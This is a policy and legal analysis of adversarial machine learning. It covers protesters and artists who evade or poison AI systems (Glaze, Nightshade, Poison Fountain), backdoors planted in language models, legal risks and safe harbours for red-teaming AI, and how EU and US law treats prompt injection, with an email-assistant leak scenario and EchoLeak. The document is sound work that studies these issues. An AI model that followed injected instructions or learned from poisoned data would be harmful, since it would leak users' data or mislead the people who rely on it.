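In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme to make machine learning "incapable of being deceived", and Albert and colleagues ask who was supposed to be doing the deceiving. The usual terms, "attacker" and "defender", can produce odd results. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) studied people who alter their own photos so that companies cannot learn to recognise their faces. They followed convention and called these people attackers and the company the defender, though they remarked that the company was the one that wanted to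 breach someone's privacy.

Albert and colleagues support the second premise with three examples. Someone who suspects that a face recognition company used their photo could check by membership inference, which might help them decide whether they can sue. A photographer at a protest could alter pictures before posting them so that software does not pick out the protesters' faces. And if a lender uses a model that outsiders cannot inspect, an attack may be one of the few ways to find out whether its decisions depend on race or gender. They call this last attack model inversion, which normally means reconstructing private data from a model's outputs. But they describe outsiders recovering the model itself, which is closer to what most researchers call model extraction.

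A defence against attackers can also block auditors, because it responds to what people do, whatever their motive. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from one group and 50% from another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs decisions on nearly 400 applicants from each group. If the lender limits each outsider to 100 queries to stop competitors from copying its model, it also prevents this audit.

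But the lender could give an auditor proper access, and the face recognition company could tell people whether it has their photo. In these two cases, hardening removes one way of getting the information, but the operator can provide another. The premise is strongest for evasion, because protesters are hiding from the operator and so have no such substitute.

Albert and colleagues take the meaning of "political" in the conclusion from the political theorist Langdon Winner. A design is political if it opens options for some people and closes them for others. Winner's best-known example is a set of low bridges on the roads from New York City to Long Island, supposedly built to keep out buses and the poorer residents who rode them. Scholars have disputed that story, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The argument shows that whoever hardens a system should find out whom they are hardening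 it against, not that hardening is wrong.

### An arms race with protesters

Albert and colleagues also tell a story about where hardening can lead. A state uses face recognition to suppress a peaceful protest, and the protesters put on masks. The state adopts software that recognises partly covered faces, so the protesters switch to clothing designed to confuse it. The state then hardens its system with a free toolkit from the Chinese technology company Baidu, and the protesters turn to specially printed glasses. Finally, the state gives up on face recognition and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk.

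Researchers had already published work on each of these techniques. A security engineer would normally recommend every step the state takes, yet the state ends up with a more intrusive system than it started with. But the story is a scenario, not evidence of what states do. A state might well adopt gait recognition even if nobody resisted, since it also works on people too far away for a camera to capture their faces.

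To prevent such a spiral, Albert and colleagues want vendors to refuse to harden systems for clients who would use them against protesters, and to turn away governments with poor human rights records. They borrow these ideas from efforts to restrain the spyware industry, and admit that voluntary measures have had limited success there. They also suggest that security tools should log and report how clients use them and what attacks the tools encounter, though these logs could help a government find its critics.

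### What researchers in the field assume

In a follow-up study, *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) examined whether researchers consider any of this. They drew on a requirement that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced in 2020 for authors to describe the broader impact of their work, both good and bad. Of the 1,918 accepted papers, 91 dealt with attacks on how models function or with defences against them, and 88 of those included an impact statement. At least two members of the team read each paper, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

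| Assumption in the statement | Present | Absent | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness is good whatever the system is for | 62 | 11 | 15 |
| Attackers are bad and defenders are good | 38 | 8 | 42 |

Only 13 statements mentioned harm to society other than security problems, and 5 discussed the ethics of doing the research. Most of the 36 that named a specific use cited self-driving cars or healthcare, where few people would object to a more robust system. But a method developed for hospitals may work just as well for police cameras. One of the dissenting papers pointed out that no technique for improving robustness can be limited to good applications.

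These counts are weak evidence of what the researchers believe. The statements were a new requirement, and 58 of the 88 mainly repeated the paper's conclusions, so many authors may have written them with little thought. The people who classified the statements were also testing a thesis. The sample left out attacks on the privacy of training data, such as membership inference, and researchers who study those may be more likely to see a model's owner as the threat. The study does show that few authors felt any need to say whom a defence might hurt.

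### The mask and the hospital

Masks can hide both protesters and bank robbers. Suppose 10,000 masked people join a march and 5 of them are wanted for violent crimes. To find those 5, the police need a system that can recognise everyone there. If it wrongly matches 1 innocent person in 1,000 to the wanted list, it will also flag about 10 innocent people. A bank has an easier choice, because only a few masked people come to its door and a guard can ask them to show their faces.

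Customers expect a bank to know who they are, but people at a march generally do not expect the police to record their names. These norms support a reasonable case for hardening the bank's cameras and a much weaker one for hardening those over the square. But if one police network runs both sets of cameras, an improvement made for the bank will also work in the square unless a rule forbids using it there.

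The argument has little force for the hospital triage system. A patient who tricks it into moving their scan up the list moves other patients down, and one of them may be sicker. Poisoning could be even worse. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment in which researchers corrupted a healthcare dataset and changed the dosages of a tenth of the patients by 359%. No plausible protest would justify doing this to real patients, so the hospital should make its system as hard to manipulate as it can afford.

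Even so, patients have good reasons to want outsiders to examine the system. It may rank scans from some groups of patients too low, or its developer may have used records without permission. The hospital can block manipulation and still allow inspection, as long as it doesn't treat every unusual query as an attack.

### Artists who spoil training data

Artists are a harder case because they have a real grievance, but some of their methods can hurt bystanders. Companies trained image generators on pictures from the web without asking the people who made them. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) describes two common responses. In a data strike, people delete or withhold their work, as some fan fiction writers have done. In data poisoning, they publish material meant to spoil the training, and other fan fiction writers have written sexually explicit stories for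 this purpose.

Visual artists can use software to resist AI training on their work. Glaze makes faint changes to a picture so that a model trained on it learns the wrong style. Nightshade is designed to corrupt what a model produces for a particular prompt, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in its first five days. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and identifies 3,312 actions against AI that people discussed or reported taking. In the communities devoted to arguing about AI, 55.8% of the actions targeted web crawling or training data, mostly by cloaking images as Glaze does. Only 4.6% involved data poisoning.

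The image tools protect artists much less than they first seemed to. *Glaze* (2023) reported that artists still rated the protection successful more than 87% of the time after simple attempts to remove it. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, then tested Glaze and two similar tools on the work of 10 artists. They asked people to compare imitations based on protected and unprotected pictures, and concluded that a forger could easily get past all three tools with existing methods. Glaze's developers responded with a version that resists those particular methods. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, later removed six kinds of protection with ordinary image generators, so a forger no longer needed a special method.

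Artists are at a disadvantage because they can't improve the protection on a picture once a company has copied it, while the company can wait for a better model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed the same problem with Fawkes, a tool that alters photos to prevent face recognition. Fawkes appeared in July 2020 and reached 500,000 downloads, but it did not work against a recognition model published in March 2021. Some of its users may have posted photos they would otherwise have kept offline, leaving them with less privacy than if the tool had never existed.

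Evasion reverses the order of moves, because the operator of a camera has to choose a defence before the protester chooses what to wear. Specially printed glasses are therefore more likely to work than altered photos.

Spoiled text and code may also be harder for companies to deal with than spoiled images. A service called Poison Fountain gives web crawlers material that reads normally but contains deliberate errors. Zhang and colleagues found defects in 66.5% of its code samples, yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public filter for training data, compared with 95.0% of real code. They also found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl, a web archive with billions of pages in each snapshot. Other researchers have planted a backdoor in language models with only 250 documents, but they designed those documents for the purpose. Nobody has shown that Poison Fountain's output makes a model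 noticeably worse.

If it did, the people harmed would include programmers who rely on a coding assistant and never copied anyone's art. *Data Leverage* (2020) presents poisoning as a way for the public to bargain with technology companies. It acknowledges that poisoning involves deception and affects other users, and leaves open when it is acceptable. Cloaking is easier to defend because a cloaked picture mainly affects imitations of the artist who made it, and a company can avoid the problem by leaving the picture out of its training data. If a company detects and deletes altered pictures, the poisoning becomes a data strike, which would satisfy many artists.

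### Should people rely on law instead?

One might object that people should get their rights from law, not from flaws in other people's systems. A flaw helps anyone with the skill to exploit it, including a robber, but not people who have never heard of the right tool. The operator can also fix it at any time without explaining why. A law can forbid a use altogether, and several US cities had barred their police from using face recognition by early 2020. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues show that altering photos is a poor defence against face recognition, and conclude that legislation is the only hope for people who want to avoid it.

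The usual objection to relying on law is that it often arrives late, or that the deployer writes it. Clearview AI built a face recognition service from photos on the public internet, and in 2020 anyone who wanted to opt out had to send the company a picture of their government identification. Artists sued the image-generation company Stability AI in 2023, and more than two years later *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) still described the case as active. A government that uses cameras to suppress protest is unlikely to ban that use.

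This reply explains why people resist, but it doesn't show that resistance protects them. The objection seems largely right for artists, because their tools tend to fail and they can't take back what a company has already copied. They need enforceable rules about consent and payment, even if these come late. The reply is stronger for a protester under a hostile government, who can't wait for the law and for whom a disguise that works for one afternoon may be enough.

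Resistance can also help bring about a law. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (2021) describes a group that wears make-up designed to fool face recognition. The group's real purpose is to protest against police use of the technology, and the make-up can serve that purpose even if the cameras recognise everyone.

Neither side of this dispute supports leaving every system vulnerable to attack. A vulnerable hospital triage system does not help protesters, and a vendor that hardens it can still refuse to harden a government's cameras, as Albert and colleagues recommended in 2020.

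### The legal risk of looking for flaws

Laws that deter criminals also deter researchers who test other people's systems. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what the owner has authorised. The Act dates from the 1980s, and it is unclear exactly how it applies to someone who sends a model unusual inputs. Siva Kumar and colleagues note that some courts have treated a breach of a website's terms of service as exceeding authorised access. This lets a company partly control which research is lawful by writing broad terms. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act also restricts bypassing technical measures that protect copyrighted works.

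Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of the leading AI companies prohibited much of this research. They knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. In one case, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted pictures, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account. When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking. The artist and the newspaper each had a stake in the training data and were trying to find out what a model had learned from it, much like the person with the photo in Albert and colleagues' first example.

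These risks influence which flaws researchers find. According to Longpre and colleagues, many researchers preferred Meta's Llama models because they could run them on their own computers, where nobody could close their account. Some chose milder tests than the ones they thought important, or shared their results only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had gone ahead with such research. It excludes anyone the risks had deterred entirely, so it may understate the problem.

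Longpre and colleagues propose two commitments from companies. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue anyone who tests its systems in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. These rules typically require testers to avoid harming users, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The second is a technical safe harbour, in which the company tries not to suspend researchers' accounts and offers an appeal when it does. The company could also let universities or non-profits decide who gets access.

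The legal promise depends on what people did, so someone who stole data would lose its protection even if they claimed to be a researcher. The technical promise is harder to keep, because a company has to decide whether to suspend an account before it knows what the user intends. Longpre and colleagues also insist that companies should not be the only judges of good faith, as Meta's and Anthropic's policies then allowed them to be. A company can give up only its own right to sue, so it cannot protect a researcher from prosecution if, for example, a test makes an image generator produce illegal pictures of children.

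### Where to report a flaw

A tester who finds a flaw also needs someone to report it to. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately and gives the people responsible time to fix it before publishing, as Aim Security did with EchoLeak. This is harder when a flaw affects several companies' products. If a weakness in one language model affects four email assistants, the finder may have to contact the model's developer and the company behind each assistant.

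In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They found five problems. Researchers often don't know which channels exist. The channels differ in what they accept and in what information they ask for; one form had 7 fields and another had 53. Recipients rarely pass reports on to others who need them, and people who find flaws get little guidance about material that is illegal even to possess. Only 3 of the 12 channels accept anonymous reports, which matters to anyone who fears a lawsuit.

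A single form can produce a standard report of a flaw, which the finder can send to several organisations at once. Its developers worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and with groups that coordinate the disclosure of ordinary software flaws. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends adding centres that forward reports by subject, so that a company could subscribe to every report about a model it uses. The form doesn't oblige anyone to fix the flaws reported.

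### What companies and governments had adopted by 2026

In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside testers. Existing promises mostly covered conventional security. For example, a policy IBM (2025) published that month protects good-faith testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", so it might not cover a researcher who shows that a lending model discriminates.

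In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, announced a safe harbour specifically for AI research. Johnson (2026) reports in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that it extends to research on safety and unexpected behaviour. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers and to support them if someone else does. Adoption is voluntary, and leading developers have kept tighter control of outside testing. OpenAI selects and commissions the members of its testing network. Under its policy, Anthropic allows only the minimum testing needed to prove that a flaw exists and asks researchers to coordinate the timing of publication.

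Governments have moved more slowly on this. The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told Johnson that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the EU's code for developers of general-purpose models as a voluntary tool. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, the final version of the code makes independent external evaluation mandatory. This gives outside experts a role but does not by itself protect a person who tests a model uninvited.

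*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the advocacy project Disclose.io, examined ten bills on advanced AI in seven US states, four of which had become law by August. None makes researchers liable for anything or gives them a safe harbour. Most require large developers to plan for cyberattacks without distinguishing authorised tests from real attacks. Disclose.io thinks this will give developers one more reason to refuse ambiguous requests from security researchers who use their models, but it acknowledges that this is an inference and that developers were refusing such requests before the bills existed.

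Connecticut's law does make the distinction. It defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation, and that impairs data or a system, so an authorised test does not count. But the system's owner normally gives authorisation, and a lender is unlikely to authorise an audit that might show it discriminates. An unauthorised audit that impairs no data or system would also fall outside the definition, but it could still breach the lender's terms of service.

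## What the law requires and where it does not reach

Anti-hacking laws restrict outsiders, while other laws require companies to secure the ML systems they make or use. Legislators have used three tests to decide who has that duty. The main security duties in the EU's AI Act depend on what a system is used for. Those in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act depend on whether a company sells the system as a connected product. Rules for the most advanced models, in the EU and several US states, depend on how much computing power was used to build the model or how much its developer earns.

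### Use, product and size

*High-risk AI systems*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains how a system's use can make it high-risk under the AI Act. A system is high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. In employment, for example, ranking job applicants is a listed purpose. AI is also high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. A hospital triage system that ranks scans will usually qualify this way, as a medical device.

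The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, such as smart doorbells and email programs. Manufacturers must assess their products' security risks, sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. The Act also covers a manufacturer's cloud service if a product needs it for one of its functions, but mostly leaves out services that people use only through a web browser. It excludes medical devices, which have their own rules.

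The third test ignores both use and packaging. As EY (2025) explains, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the "high impact capabilities" that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. A common rule of thumb for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU threshold. With 400 billion parameters it needs 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold but still below the 10²⁶ in California's SB 53.

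A developer above the EU threshold must keep both the model and its physical infrastructure secure, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. It must also test the model against attacks, and the European Commission's *Recital 114* allows outside experts to do some of this testing. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they protect the weights of unreleased models.

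| Rule | What triggers it | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | A listed use, or a role in a regulated product | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A product with a digital connection | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
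| AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue | 72 hours | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations |

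The EU percentages apply when they exceed the fixed sum, except for smaller companies under the AI Act. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, and the audits start in 2028.

The deadlines are hard to compare because each law covers different events. Suppose an attacker uses prompt injection to make an installed email assistant forward 10,000 medical letters. Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The model's developer would probably have nothing to report in California, where most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Even the theft of a model's weights counts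 there only if it leads to death or injury. The EU's voluntary code of practice is stricter and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach such as stolen weights.

EchoLeak, the chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, would not have triggered the 24-hour duty either, because no attacker is known to have used it.

### What Article 15(5) requires

Article 15(5) contains the AI Act's main security duty for high-risk systems. The text, which European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces, has three parts:

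1. The system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.
2. The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".
3. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five problems: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

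Prompt injection is not on the list, but if following an unauthorized party's instructions counts as an error, it fits the description of inputs designed to make a model err.

The second part makes deployment context legally relevant. If few outsiders can submit images to a triage system, its provider could reasonably leave out an expensive certificate of robustness to tiny image changes. But it would struggle to justify letting anyone on the hospital network upload scans. A fixed list of compulsory defences could easily have required the certificate and allowed the open uploads.

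The disadvantage is that the provider must judge circumstances the hospital knows better. Article 13 of the Act helps by requiring the provider's instructions to state the level of cybersecurity it has tested and any foreseeable circumstances that could change that level, but there is no agreed unit for measuring it. A hospital can compare two products' error rates fairly easily. Their resistance to attack is harder to compare because the providers' statements may rest on quite different assumptions about the attacker.

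Article 15 also treats accidents and attacks slightly differently. For errors and faults it requires "technical and organisational measures", while the paragraph on attacks mentions only technical solutions. But a defence against attacks can also be organisational, such as a rule that a radiologist must look at every emergency scan within an hour. The provider cannot run the radiology department, but it can put the rule in its instructions, which the Act requires deployers to follow.

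The words "unauthorised third parties" also cover people with good reasons to interfere. Remote biometric identification is on the high-risk list, as Statewatch's *Annex I* shows, so where such a system is lawful, its provider must make it resist a protester in patterned glasses as well as a robber in a mask. Albert and colleagues wanted vendors to refuse to harden face recognition for governments that would use it against protesters, but under the Act, a vendor in the EU could avoid hardening the system only by refusing to sell it.

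### How a draft standard turns the duty into steps

Providers need something more specific than "appropriate". CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft from two European standards bodies with the number prEN 18282, sets out a procedure for meeting Article 15(5). In the case of the triage system, it might go like this:

1. **Determine the circumstances.** The provider describes where the system will operate and lists what needs protection, such as the model, the training scans and the connection to the hospital's image archive.
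2. **Identify vulnerabilities.** The system might retrain on scans whose origin nobody checks.
3. **Identify threats.** An intruder might add altered scans to the archive.
4. **Determine the risks.** The provider decides which combinations of threat and vulnerability matter, and whether to accept each risk or treat it.
5. **Select measures.** For each of the five problems in Article 15(5), the draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding, resolving and controlling.
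6. **Test and document.** The provider records its assumptions about what an attacker knows, and tests again when certain events in the system's life require it.

The five kinds of measure in step 5 do different jobs. Against poisoned training data, the hospital and its provider might use these:

| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Accept training scans only from registered scanners |
| Detect | Rank the same set of old scans after each retraining and look for changes |
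| Respond | Stop using the rankings and read scans in order of arrival |
| Resolve | Remove the altered scans and retrain the model |
| Control | Limit how long any scan can wait, whatever its rank |

The draft defines a control as a measure that limits or contains the consequences of an attack, and the measure can be organisational. The one-hour rule therefore fits the draft's definition more easily than the Act's own wording.

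The draft accepts that no provider can eliminate every risk. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible because many published defences fail against attackers who adapt. How well it works depends largely on who reads the justification. For most systems on the Annex III list, the provider assesses its own compliance, so an outsider may not read the justification until something has gone wrong.

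Some of the definitions could also lead providers to focus on the wrong attacks. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", the kind of attack that Gilmer and colleagues found hard to connect with real products. Its definition of model evasion is broader and would include a crudely cropped image. A note on cybersecurity risk refers only to harm "to an organization", although the introduction also mentions health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider that relied on the note alone could fail to consider harm to the patient.

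The draft separately defines instructions that a user types and instructions hidden in data that the system reads later. But it covers threats to generative models in a single clause, without dividing the measures against them into five kinds as it does for the older attacks. A company that makes a high-risk agent may therefore get less detailed help than one that makes an image classifier.

### New dates and late standards

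The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawmakers adopted on 8 July, postponed them with less than a month to go. The rules will now apply to systems on the Annex III list from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The regulation gives two main reasons for the delay, which are that standards were late and that countries were slow to set up national authorities.

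A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes the delay in producing these standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, while the rest were still in development.

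The security standard, prEN 18282, is one of those. National bodies began reviewing it in May 2026, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that Germany's public consultation ran until 15 July. CEN-CENELEC's status page, *prEN 18282* (2026), gives 12 January 2027 as the expected publication date. If the standard appears then and the EU cites it promptly, providers of Annex III systems will have less than 11 months to apply it. A companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was at the same stage in May. Its progress matters because prEN 18282 has no risk management process of its own and feeds its results into the provider's wider one.

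Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are also late, given that its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2026) shows that even the vocabulary was still a draft in June 2026. If a high-risk system falls under both laws and meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, the amended AI Act treats it as also meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. This saves a second assessment, but not for the triage system, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

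### Voluntary baselines

A company that does not want to wait can use *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, from ETSI, a European standards body that works mainly on telecommunications. The standard grew out of a voluntary code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025. ETSI issued a first version that April and adopted it as a European Standard in December. However, a company that follows it is not presumed to comply with the AI Act.

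Its 13 principles cover five phases of a system's life. Four concern design, five development, one deployment, two maintenance and one the end of the system's life. Most of the duties fall on three groups:

- Developers create or adapt a model or system. They must test it before release, keep an audit trail and tell operators about threats they cannot resolve.
- System operators put it into use. They must test it before deployment, log what it does and pass warnings on to its users.
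- Data custodians control the permissions and integrity of the data. They must make sure that the system's use suits the sensitivity of its training data.

One company can belong to several groups. An employer that builds its own email assistant, for example, is both developer and operator.

The standard applies to AI systems whatever their purpose, so it covers the email assistant. When a system interacts with other systems or data, developers and operators must grant it only the permissions it needs to function and assess the risk of those permissions. An employer that followed this rule would have to explain why an assistant meant only to draft replies can also send them. Operators must also tell users before updating a model. This would have helped when a supplier changed the model in April, after the employer's tests in March, provided that the employer itself was told. The standard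 recommends, but does not require, repeating the security tests after a major update.

The standard also lets operators choose controls partly by cost and by their "corporate risk tolerance", which may differ from the tolerance of the people whose letters the company holds. ETSI does include a group called affected entities, but oddly defines them as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems. A hospital patient, whom the ranking affects directly, does not fit this group or any of the others. The standard provides little for affected entities anyway, beyond stating that developers and operators should support them during and after an incident.

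In the United States, the main general guidance comes from NIST and is voluntary. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, published in March 2025, defines terms for attacks and replaced the 2023 edition that ETSI still cites. In December 2025, NIST added a preliminary draft profile that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The draft helps organisations set priorities but does not require any particular defence.

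A voluntary baseline can still have practical force, because a customer can write it into a contract and a court may consider it when deciding what a careful company would have done.

### Is an email assistant high-risk?

An assistant that can read all of a person's email and send email in their name is risky, judged by the five questions about deployment context.

An assistant with access to an office mailbox usually isn't high-risk under Annex III of the EU AI Act, because the annex lists purposes, not types of access. Most of its eight areas have little to do with office mail. An assistant would fall under essential services if its provider intended it to assess people's creditworthiness, and under education if it was meant to mark exams.

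Employment is the closest area, and the European Commission has published examples that help to draw the line.

| Intended job | Status |
|---|---|
| Drafting and sending ordinary business mail | Not on the list |
| Acknowledging job applications | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Scheduling interviews | Exempt for the same reason |
| Scoring applicants' written answers to decide whom to interview | High-risk |
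| Allocating work in a law firm using a score that includes responsiveness to email | High-risk |

The exemptions do not cover listed systems that profile people, which are always high-risk under Article 6, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. A provider that considers a listed system exempt must also document its reasons before sale and register the system. In May 2026 the European Commission consulted on wider guidance, the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

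The status can change after purchase. Suppose an employer buys an ordinary assistant and sets it up to allocate work by how quickly people answer their email. The employer has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one, so the employer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendment, the software company must then supply technical documentation, explain known failure modes and give the employer access for testing. But the software company owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A cautious company will probably say this, and then the employer has to secure a system it did not build and may not be able to inspect.

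A tool that can see only reply times may therefore be high-risk, while an assistant that can send out the whole mailbox is not. Annex III exists largely to protect people from decisions that affect their lives, and a score based on reply times can keep someone from being promoted even if nobody attacks the tool. But the list is a poor guide to security because it leaves out who can supply inputs and what the system can do with them.

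Legislators could add mailbox access to the list, but that would subject many office tools, including some that only sort messages, to rules for risk management, record-keeping and conformity assessment. A rule about permissions, like ETSI's, would address the danger more directly and cost much less.

### What other laws add for the assistant

The AI Act still has some effect on an ordinary assistant. An employer must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, although the 2026 amendment does not require it to guarantee any particular level. If the underlying model exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold, its developer has duties too, but these concern the model's security and risks on a much larger scale than one company's mail. The Act requires a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access, but the maker of an ordinary assistant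 has no right to such an agreement and has to negotiate one with the developer of its model.

The Cyber Resilience Act adds requirements if the assistant comes as an app or a plug-in. From December 2027, the manufacturer must limit the product's attack surface and reduce the impact of incidents, both of which support narrow permissions. The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is harder to apply. David C thinks prompt injection may never be totally mitigated. If a language model's general tendency to follow planted text counted as a known exploitable vulnerability, hardly anyone could lawfully sell an assistant that reads outside mail. A more workable reading would apply the term to a specific weakness that attackers can use in a particular product, such as the attack chain in EchoLeak. The manufacturer would then have to break each chain it learned about and limit the damage from those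 it had not found.

Data protection law applies however the company supplies the assistant. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires security appropriate to the risk, including the risk to people whose data the organisation holds. If the assistant sends a customer's medical letter to a stranger, the employer normally has 72 hours after learning of it to notify the data protection authority. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending this to 96 hours. The employer must also tell the customer if the leak puts them at high risk. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

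The GDPR helps this customer more than any other law that applies to the assistant, but it protects only personal data. If the same injection exposed the plans for a new factory but no personal data, the GDPR would not require the employer to tell anyone.

Some sectors have further rules. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires many hospitals, energy companies and cloud providers to manage security risks and to give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and insurers to report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Both laws cover the assistant because it is part of the organisation's computer systems, whether or not it uses AI. One misdirected letter would rarely count as a significant or major incident, so the GDPR may be the only law that requires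 the organisation to report it. Liability law determines whether the customer can recover damages.

### Are the rules too heavy?

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. On this view, the 2026 amendment was "more cosmetic than real" because it postponed the demands without fixing them.

The argument is strongest for small providers. In a hypothetical case where assessing and documenting a triage system costs €300,000, a company with 500 hospital customers spends €600 per customer, while a company with 5 spends €60,000. The smaller company may have to leave the market even if its product is safer. Overlapping laws make this worse, since one product may need separate evidence for medical, AI and data protection rules.

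Defenders of the Act can point out that its security duty already varies with the risk, and that most AI systems are not high-risk. Besides changing dates, the amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI used only for convenience or efficiency does not count unless its failure would endanger someone. It also moved machinery out of the Act's direct requirements and into separate machinery rules. Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, can use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and their maximum fine is now the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover. A company in the slightly larger group with a turnover of €100 million now faces a maximum of €3 million (3%) instead of €15 million.

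Raposo's point about substance is correct for security, because the amendment left Article 15(5) unchanged. But the duty does not seem excessive. A provider that cannot say who can upload scans, or how it would notice poisoned training data, is not ready to sell a triage system. The heavier burden is proving compliance without knowing what evidence an authority will accept, so a clear standard would help more than a weaker duty. The EU partly concedes this problem in the amendment, where it attributes a burden "heavier than expected" to late standards and authorities.

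### Does the delay leave a gap?

The opposite complaint is that 2027 is too late. In 2026, the EU postponed its main security rules for high-risk AI by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for regulated products. Criminals were already advertising prompt injection tools and manipulating coding assistants in real break-ins that year.

The gap will last much longer for some systems. The rules do not apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new dates unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment clarifies that the date of the first unit counts for every later unit of the same type and model. If a company sells one triage system in July 2028, it can keep selling the same design to private hospitals for years without meeting Article 15(5). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

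This exemption could also lead a provider to put off rebuilding a weak system, because a significant change to its design would bring it under the full rules. A routine security patch probably wouldn't count as one, but separating the model from untrusted data might.

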